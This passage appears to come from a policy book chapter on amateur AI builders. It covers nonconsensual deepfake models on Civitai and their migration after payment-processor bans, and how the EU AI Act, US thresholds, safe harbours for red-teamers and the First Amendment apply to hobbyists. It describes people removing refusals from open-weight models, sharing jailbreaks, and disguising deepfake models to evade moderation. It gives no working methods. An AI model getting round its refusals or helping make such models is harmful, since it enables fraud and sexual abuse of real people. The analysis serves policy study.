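The contributors disagreed about what was wrong. Some stressed consent, but others thought it was acceptable to make sexual fakes of somebody for private enjoyment, because they believed most of the harm came from posting them.

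Outside pressure explains some of the project's good behaviour. After press reports linked it to pornography, Google stopped listing it in search results, GitHub hid its page from anyone not logged in, and Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the project published its statement of ethics in response. He also removed pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login restriction.

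GitHub got these changes without deleting any code, the clearest case of a host altering how builders behaved. GitHub was less consistent with other projects. The project's leaders complained that a rival linked directly to a pornographic site and apparently faced no restrictions. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) found that GitHub had kept one long-standing face-swapping project but quickly disabled some other deepfake projects after users reported them.

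### Models of real people on Civitai

Good face-swapping took patience, but from 2022 open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion made fakes much easier to produce, because hobbyists could train an adapter. This is a small add-on file that lets a large model reproduce one new thing, such as a painter's style or a person's face. Most adapters use a method called LoRA, and people often call the files LoRAs. A hobbyist needs only a few dozen photographs of someone and a good home computer to train one.

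Civitai, an American site launched in November 2022 with venture capital, became the main place to share these adapters. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models there that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Not everyone tagged this way was famous, as one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues went through about 15,000 popular image models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found 2,083 that depicted identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and nearly all were on Civitai.

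Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted models using the site's own marker for real people instead of the makers' tags and got a similar total, 33,804. Combining models of the same person left about 16,000 names. Many makers had disguised the names by replacing letters with numbers or symbols, which suggests they expected moderators to object.

None of this shows how many downloads led to sexual images. Someone might want a model of an actor for a harmless joke, and only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy". But makers had a reason to leave such words out, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages while allowing models that could produce them, as long as the sample images were decent. Some makers still hinted at sexual use in their descriptions, and one wrote that they had trained the model on explicit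 pictures.

Money explains little of this work. Visitors could tip makers in Buzz, the site's currency, but all the "Celebrity" models together had received only about $1,500, or roughly four cents each. About half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such a model had uploaded only one. One user had uploaded 975, which looks like collecting, as does the output of some of the people who strip refusals from text models.

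In late 2023 Civitai also introduced its own bounties, which let users offer Buzz to whoever made the model or picture they wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* soon reported at least one request for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) collected 4,847 bounties from roughly the first fourteen months. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 were openly for sexual material, but anyone who received an adapter could use it however they liked on their own computer. The average payment across all bounties was about $5 or $6, hardly enough to attract a professional.

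Other users occasionally objected. When they questioned the ethics of one man's request, he replied that the pictures showed his wife. Nobody could check this, and the woman pictured had no way to confirm or deny it.

Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but they persisted. The site had a notice for requests involving a real person, saying that only decent images were allowed. Ghosh and colleagues found this notice on 14 of the 24 sexual requests, so the site had identified a real person in those 14 and left the requests up.

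### The payment companies

Bad publicity had led Civitai to make limited changes before. After an investigation by the news site 404 Media, Civitai stopped its own image generator from combining celebrities' names with sexual words. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, a new content filter annoyed users, and Civitai soon told them that it had found a possible new computing supplier and that sexual images might return the next day.

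The companies that handled Civitai's card payments had more influence. In the spring of 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai banned depictions of incest and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users earning money from it.

This wasn't enough to keep its payment processor. On 19 May Civitai announced that it would stop taking cards on 23 May, so nobody would be able to buy Buzz or start a membership (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). On 22 May it said it was removing every model and image of a real person, including non-sexual ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week.

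According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also gave new American and European laws as part of the reason for the ban. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, that same week. But the law didn't require websites to remove models, and the deadline came from the payment companies. They succeeded within a month, after two years of press reports and Civitai's own rule on bounties had failed.

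According to 404 Media (2025), many of Civitai's users had moved their models to Tensor.Art, a rival site, but in July it too restricted sexual content and depictions of real celebrities because of payment companies.

Hosts give in to payment companies because they need money for staff and computers. The hobbyists who made the models had received an average of about 50 cents each in tips, so losing that income mattered little to them. Card companies are also clumsy regulators. They don't have to prove that anything is illegal or hear appeals, and the rule they obtained covered a satirist's model of Vladimir Putin as well as a model of someone's ex-girlfriend.

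From 31 July 2025, Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, prohibited people from using its models to make sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) said that the site was therefore dropping the company's core models from its own generator. People could no longer use those models on Civitai's computers, but anyone who had already downloaded them could still run them at home.

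### Where the models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The site had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and its users had already begun organising an archive on Discord. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

The archivists gave the copied models names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Users found them through a separate website the archivists had built. Hugging Face didn't reply to questions. Hawkins and colleagues had thought its rules already forbade models of people who hadn't consented, but 404 Media found nothing in them that explicitly did, an ambiguity the company could easily resolve with one sentence.

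About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared in one place within two months. Others may have survived on private computers or elsewhere, so the number the ban destroyed is unknown. Maiberg (2025), who covered the ban for 404 Media, had expected it to significantly hamper the making of such images, "at least temporarily". The ban may have helped obscure people more than film stars, because few users would have archived a model of an unknown person with a dozen downloads.

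The copies are also harder for victims to find. Suppose somebody had trained a model on photographs of Marta from her employer's website and put it on Civitai under her name. She could have searched for it and used the site's form to ask for its removal. If an archivist has since uploaded it to Hugging Face as "Test model", far fewer strangers will come across it, but Marta won't find it to request its removal either.

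Some of the trade moved to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief increase in posts there about models and other tools in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban. The delay makes it less certain that the ban caused the increase, and Tensor.Art's new rules may have contributed.

A year later, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reported that nearly all the sexual models people shared on 4chan came through a single public archive. About 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original site at least once, but people could still download them. The paper recommends blocking harmful models at upload, which makes sense if deleted models remain available elsewhere. This would be easier when a model is named after a real person than when it has an uninformative name such as "Test model".

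The adapters of real people that circulated on 4chan covered 492 celebrities, compared with about 16,000 people on Civitai before the ban. The difference doesn't measure the ban's effect, because it compares what one forum shared with a whole catalogue, but it fits the idea that enthusiasts mostly rescued models of famous women. 4chan's users don't need a ready-made model to target somebody they know, because they can ask another user to make the picture.

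### The Take It Down Act and MrDeepfakes

The Take It Down Act passed the House of Representatives on 28 April 2025, and Trump had already said he would sign it. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them when a victim asks. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down permanently. The site said a "critical service provider" had withdrawn its service. Some reports linked the shutdown to the Act, but nobody has confirmed the link.

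Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's board for sexual requests and two other sites, which they declined to name. To estimate what deepfake activity would have been without the law and the closure, they combined ordinary pornographic sections of the same site, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before those events.

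Deepfake activity rose above this estimate on all three sites. One of the unnamed sites averaged 737 extra posts and 111 extra contributors a week, and the other had about 103 extra posts in its section for AI images. The 4chan board had about 3,300 extra posts a week. In 86% of a sample of 1,000 threads from the board, posters asked for synthetic sexual images, mostly of private people they described as wives, girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

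Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved from one site to another. Some surely did, but migration can't account for most of the rise. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or about 130 a week, and one of the other sites alone gained more than five times that many a week. The rise on that site had begun in March, before either event. Image generators were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posting in the deepfake sections much more than in the ordinary sections used for comparison. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

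The study shows that neither the prospect of federal prosecution nor the loss of a major site visibly reduced activity, but it doesn't show that the law made things worse. Earlier measures had also disappointed. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

The figures also stop too early to judge the part of the law most likely to help victims, the removal process that platforms had until May 2026 to set up. Up to September 2025, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the three sites were taking anything down. They thought users knew about the law but weren't deterred by it. Seeing others go to prison may deter more people, just as booter customers became more worried about arrest after the police takedowns.

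The Act also misses most of the hobbyists described here, because it punishes publishing a fake image but not publishing a model for making one. In Britain, the Online Safety Act of 2023 similarly covered sharing sexual deepfakes, and critics complained that it left out making them. By early 2025 the government had said it would make creating them a crime too.

Britain has put pressure on hosts through Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces websites' duty to assess and reduce illegal content. Ofcom sent formal demands for information to 4chan and to one of the two unnamed sites, but their deepfake sections still grew. Wagner and Cetinic noted that Civitai responded to the rules by restricting access from Britain. This protected the company but did not help British women whose likenesses people abroad had downloaded.

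One small sign suggests that the law affected a builder directly. In September 2025 a 4chan user asked where to find more models, and somebody recommended a maker who shared his work only by torrent "because he is American". If that was the reason, worry about American law led him to avoid websites, which can delete his files or identify him, but he still shared his work.

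## Laws, platform rules and proposals that reach amateur AI builders

Like the Take It Down Act, laws written specifically for AI mostly do not cover amateurs who build and publish models. As of December 2026, a hobbyist who removes an open-weight model's refusals and uploads the result has almost no duties under these laws, because lawmakers mostly had large companies in mind. Criminal law, the model's licence and the host's rules still apply.

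### The European Union's one-third line

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of these laws. Under the definitions reproduced in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a "provider" can be a private person who charges nothing. Someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity has no duties as a user. Marta therefore has no such duties when she runs an uncensored model on her laptop for herself, but uploading one could make her a provider.

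The relevant duties fall on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations.

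Providers must write technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Anyone who releases a model under a genuinely free licence, with its weights, architecture and instructions public, only has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Providers lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also declare it for smaller models. Providers also lose the exemption if they make money from the model in certain ways. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that these include charging for commercial use and collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data serve only security. A hobbyist who makes people register to keep out troublemakers should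 therefore keep the exemption, but will lose it by selling the list.

Most hobbyists modify other people's models, and the Act does not specify when that makes them providers. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued that July, a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. The Commission said that few modifications met this threshold at the time, but expected more to do so as people used more computing to modify models.

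Some hobbyists may fall outside the rules for another reason. Placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, which normally treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as non-commercial. That would cover someone who uploads one model, but it's less clear that it would cover the account that published uncensored models from 72 families in 79 days, or a hobbyist who takes payment for requests.

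### An hour on one graphics card

Suppose Marta downloads an open model trained with 10²⁵ operations and spends an hour modifying it on one good graphics card. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the card does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in that hour. The threshold, a third of the original compute, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than 900,000 times as much. Her card would have to run continuously for about 106 years to reach it, and a thousand such cards would need 39 days.

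If she doesn't know how much computing the makers used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. This is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, the same as in Marta's example, and a third of 10²³ for any other model. Her card would reach the lower figure after a little over a year. Removing refusals at home takes far less computing than either.

The computing threshold makes sense for someone who retrains a model on a huge new collection of text, but computing is a poor measure of what refusal removal does. An hour's work can make a model help with fraud without teaching it anything new. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found services for criminals built on models altered in roughly this way. *The Open Weight Paradox* similarly criticises American export controls for concentrating on the making of large models when most capabilities spread through later fine-tuning.

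Hacker and Holweg proposed a different test in 2025, based on the kind of change made, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). Minor fine-tuning would be insubstantial, but heavy fine-tuning, training on human feedback and "jailbreaking and related interventions" would be substantial. Removing refusals would presumably count as substantial too, so a rule based on this test could reach thousands of hobbyists.

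It isn't clear what regulators would gain, because none of Marta's duties would restore the model's refusals. If the original model was above the systemic-risk threshold, she would have to notify the Commission, test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, although anybody could already download them. If it was below the threshold, she would only have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the data she had used.

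The Commission could still change its approach. Its underlying test includes changes in systemic risk, and it described the one-third figure as only indicative. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, so hobbyists can reasonably rely on the one-third figure for now.

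Few people on Hugging Face seem worried about the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications there, along with a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. They found just over 1,500 mentions of the Act. Most were about who was responsible for complying, with little about how anyone had complied. Some uploaders wrote that the Act didn't apply to them because their model wasn't general-purpose. They were often probably right, so the small number of mentions isn't evidence of widespread law-breaking.

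The Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, could apply to more amateurs. Providers of systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. A hobbyist who runs a free image generator on a public web page may well be such a provider. Marking would do little about models people run at home, because anyone with the code can remove a watermark, as the leaders of the face-swapping project concluded.

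### American thresholds

Nobody in the United States needs federal permission to publish a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or distributing models (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The part most likely to affect an amateur is an instruction to the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

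In August the White House showed companies its plan for choosing AI models to review, which left out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Citing American press accounts, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review covered only closed American models with leading abilities in cyberattack and defence, though the government might include an open model that made a big leap.

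The government had not published this framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, and called it a de facto licensing system. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 that June suggests he had a point, since the government stopped people using the model without a licensing law. But a government can pressure a company with offices and customers much more easily than it can pressure the owner of a pseudonymous account.

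State laws also set thresholds far above what an amateur could reach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Marta's card would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

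The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would scale duties such as audits and incident reports to the developer's size. One of its sponsors said it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A Senate draft reported in September would go further by letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both proposals would replace at least some state rules with national ones.

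A determined developer can also build a powerful model without crossing a computing threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to do this, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and using more computing power when the model answers a question. Hobbyists already do the first two because they can't afford anything else.

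### Laws about what a tool is for

Some older criminal laws cover tools based on their intended or likely use, however little computing it took to make them. Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to make or supply a program or data intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply it believing that it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

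If Marta lived in Britain and posted her recipe exploit for study, a court would have to decide whether she thought a criminal would probably use it. German law is a little more lenient. Its criminal code covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, but in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that it wasn't enough for a program to be suitable for crime. The Austrian court that acquitted the bootkit's author reasoned similarly.

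These laws are hard to apply to uncensored models, because one model has so many uses. They are easier to apply when a maker advertises a model as a tool for writing malware, since prosecutors could use the advertisement as evidence. A bill the British government introduced in 2025 applied the same approach to AI models made for generating sexual images of children, for which it is much harder to claim an innocent purpose.

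### What still binds Marta

If Marta uses her altered model to write phishing emails or break into a stranger's computer, the laws against fraud and hacking apply just as if she had done the work by hand. The model's small size is no defence, and the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research would help her only if she had been trying to fix something.

She also has to follow the original model's licence, though few companies would take the trouble to identify and sue a hobbyist. A standard free-software licence probably doesn't restrict what she does with the model.

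Hugging Face can delete her upload or close her account without going to court, so its terms are the rules most likely to affect her. The site has rarely enforced them against uncensored models, but a host can change what it allows within a week, without a vote or an appeal, as Civitai's users found.

### Protecting people who test AI in good faith

Most proposals for amateurs concern people who attack a company's model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others, asked AI companies to promise voluntarily not to take legal action against people who test models in the public interest and follow accepted practice for disclosing flaws, and not to close their accounts for that testing. The second promise may matter more to hobbyists, who are much more likely to be banned than sued.

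Some companies already offered protection, but Meta and Anthropic had kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. The paper's most important condition was that companies should give up sole control of this decision. A company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to doubt the finder's motives. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in support.

The promises protect only people who follow the disclosure rules. This limits the risk, which a company might raise as an objection, that a fraudster could call himself a researcher when he gets caught. This condition would also exclude Pliny's circle as long as they post jailbreaks immediately. The promises would most help people who want to report privately but worry about losing an account they use for work. They would not help someone who alters an open model at home, since that person has no account to lose.

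Longpre and others followed up in 2025 with a proposal for shared reporting. People who found flaws would use a standard form, every company would accept reports on a wide range of problems, and a central body would pass each report to everyone it affected. CERT/CC has done something like this for software since the 1980s. The case for shared reporting is stronger with jailbreaks, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. Today Marta would have to find the right address at each company, and each might give her a different answer.

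Such a body would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that thieves would want, including many that nobody could fully fix. It would also have to decide when to publish them. If it kept them all secret, it would repeat the arrangement that Pliny's group refused in the jailbreak contests, but if it published on a deadline, some companies would stop cooperating.

### Holding back the strongest weights

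Staged release means giving a model to a few people first, watching for trouble, and then widening access. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. That August, before OpenAI had released the largest, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of it. Published weights can't be recalled, so some people think developers should never publish the weights of the strongest models.

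The benefit of delaying the release of model weights depends on what other developers publish. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Hedlin adds that most of the capable open models are Chinese. An American company that withheld its weights would therefore give defenders a few extra months at best, unless Chinese companies did the same. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models itself, so that people have less reason to build on Chinese ones.

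In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open weights. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it was published, when people had noticed they were missing, and Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thought the limits it wanted would remove everything that made open models good. All of these companies have money at stake, since Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

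Export controls are the existing American tool closest to a rule on withholding. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish. A hobbyist who downloads finished weights does so after all of those points.

### Checking uploads and vetting users

Another proposal is to make websites responsible for the models they host. Under the Commission's guidelines, when someone uploads a general-purpose model to another party's site, the provider is the uploader, not the site. A law could require the site to check uploads, act on complaints within a fixed time, or block re-uploads of files it has removed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommended blocking harmful deepfake models at upload. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues made a milder suggestion, that platforms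 offer automated checks and templates to help uploaders understand their duties.

Duties on hosts would work best where a host can recognise the harm. It can check a face adapter against the person it depicts, at least if the uploader includes sample pictures. But it can't easily tell a novelist's uncensored model from a fraudster's, because they may be the same file. A host can easily block exact copies, but changing a few of the model's numbers produces a different file that behaves almost identically. Strict duties would probably also favour large sites that can afford the staff, and push some uploaders towards torrents, which have no host to regulate.

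Vetted access would instead give trustworthy hobbyists better tools, so they have less reason to want an altered model. Marta might prove her identity, describe her recipe project and agree to let the company inspect her sessions. She would then get a version of the model that helps with exploits. So far, companies have mostly given such access to organisations, and the June order also encourages them to give "trusted partners" early access, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

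Vetting individuals costs money, and a company that approved a criminal would have to explain why. Newcomers without a track record and hobbyists who won't give their names would still miss out, as they do with some bounties. Computer clubs or universities could partly solve this by vouching for people. That would work for Marta if the dozen people who watched her demonstration were willing to say she was sensible.

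### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, any law that stopped people from publishing model weights would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts there have treated source code as speech since the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over limits on publishing his encryption program. But in 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against the hacker magazine 2600, which had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

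The Abundance Institute's *NTIA Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to a government inquiry, argued that the First Amendment also limits what the government can do about open models. Rozenshtein disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), arguing that people write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concluded that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

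Lawfare, the legal website that published Rozenshtein's essay, has also published the opposite view, that language models are models of expression and limits on them should therefore face strict scrutiny. American courts apply that test to the most suspect laws, and few survive it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that nobody at OpenAI need agree when ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, so it's hard to see whose opinion the law would be suppressing. That reply is weaker for a hobbyist who trained a model to argue for something he believes.

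No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. In October, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still recommended that any licensing system include protections for speech. The First Amendment objection threatens some proposals much more than others. A rule requiring Marta to get a licence before publishing would be the most vulnerable, while a law against using a model for fraud is at little risk. The First Amendment doesn't stop Hugging Face from deleting models, because it restrains the government and not private companies.

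### Who gets the strong models

Others share Weidmann's worry that only powerful people would have unrestricted models. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that open weights let activists fight authoritarian governments, and accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop them. A dissident who relies on a company's chatbot can lose access if the company gives in to a government, and her questions are stored on the company's servers. The Abundance Institute makes an economic argument, that open models increase competition.

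One reply is that the authoritarian government gets the weights too. Some open models also come with a government's restrictions built in, as the Chinese models' refusals in Sokhansanj's tests show. But those refusals support the essay's case, because hobbyists can remove them from an open model but not from a closed one.

Another reply is that open-weight models discourage investment in the most advanced models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress in this way. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this and argues that the policy debate has the wrong target, since Washington took its harshest measures in response to chip smuggling and fraudulent access to companies' models. If Ball is right, people who think AI is moving too fast might count the slowdown as a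 point in favour of open weights.

The proposals differ in how much power they would concentrate. Safe harbours would slightly reduce the companies' power, while vetted access would increase it by letting them choose who gets the stronger tools. Temporarily delaying the release of weights would concentrate less power than permanently withholding them, provided that the delay ends. Thresholds like California's leave amateurs free and put the burden on the companies that already have the most power. That is a good reason to set them high, even though they don't cover the hour's work on Marta's graphics card.
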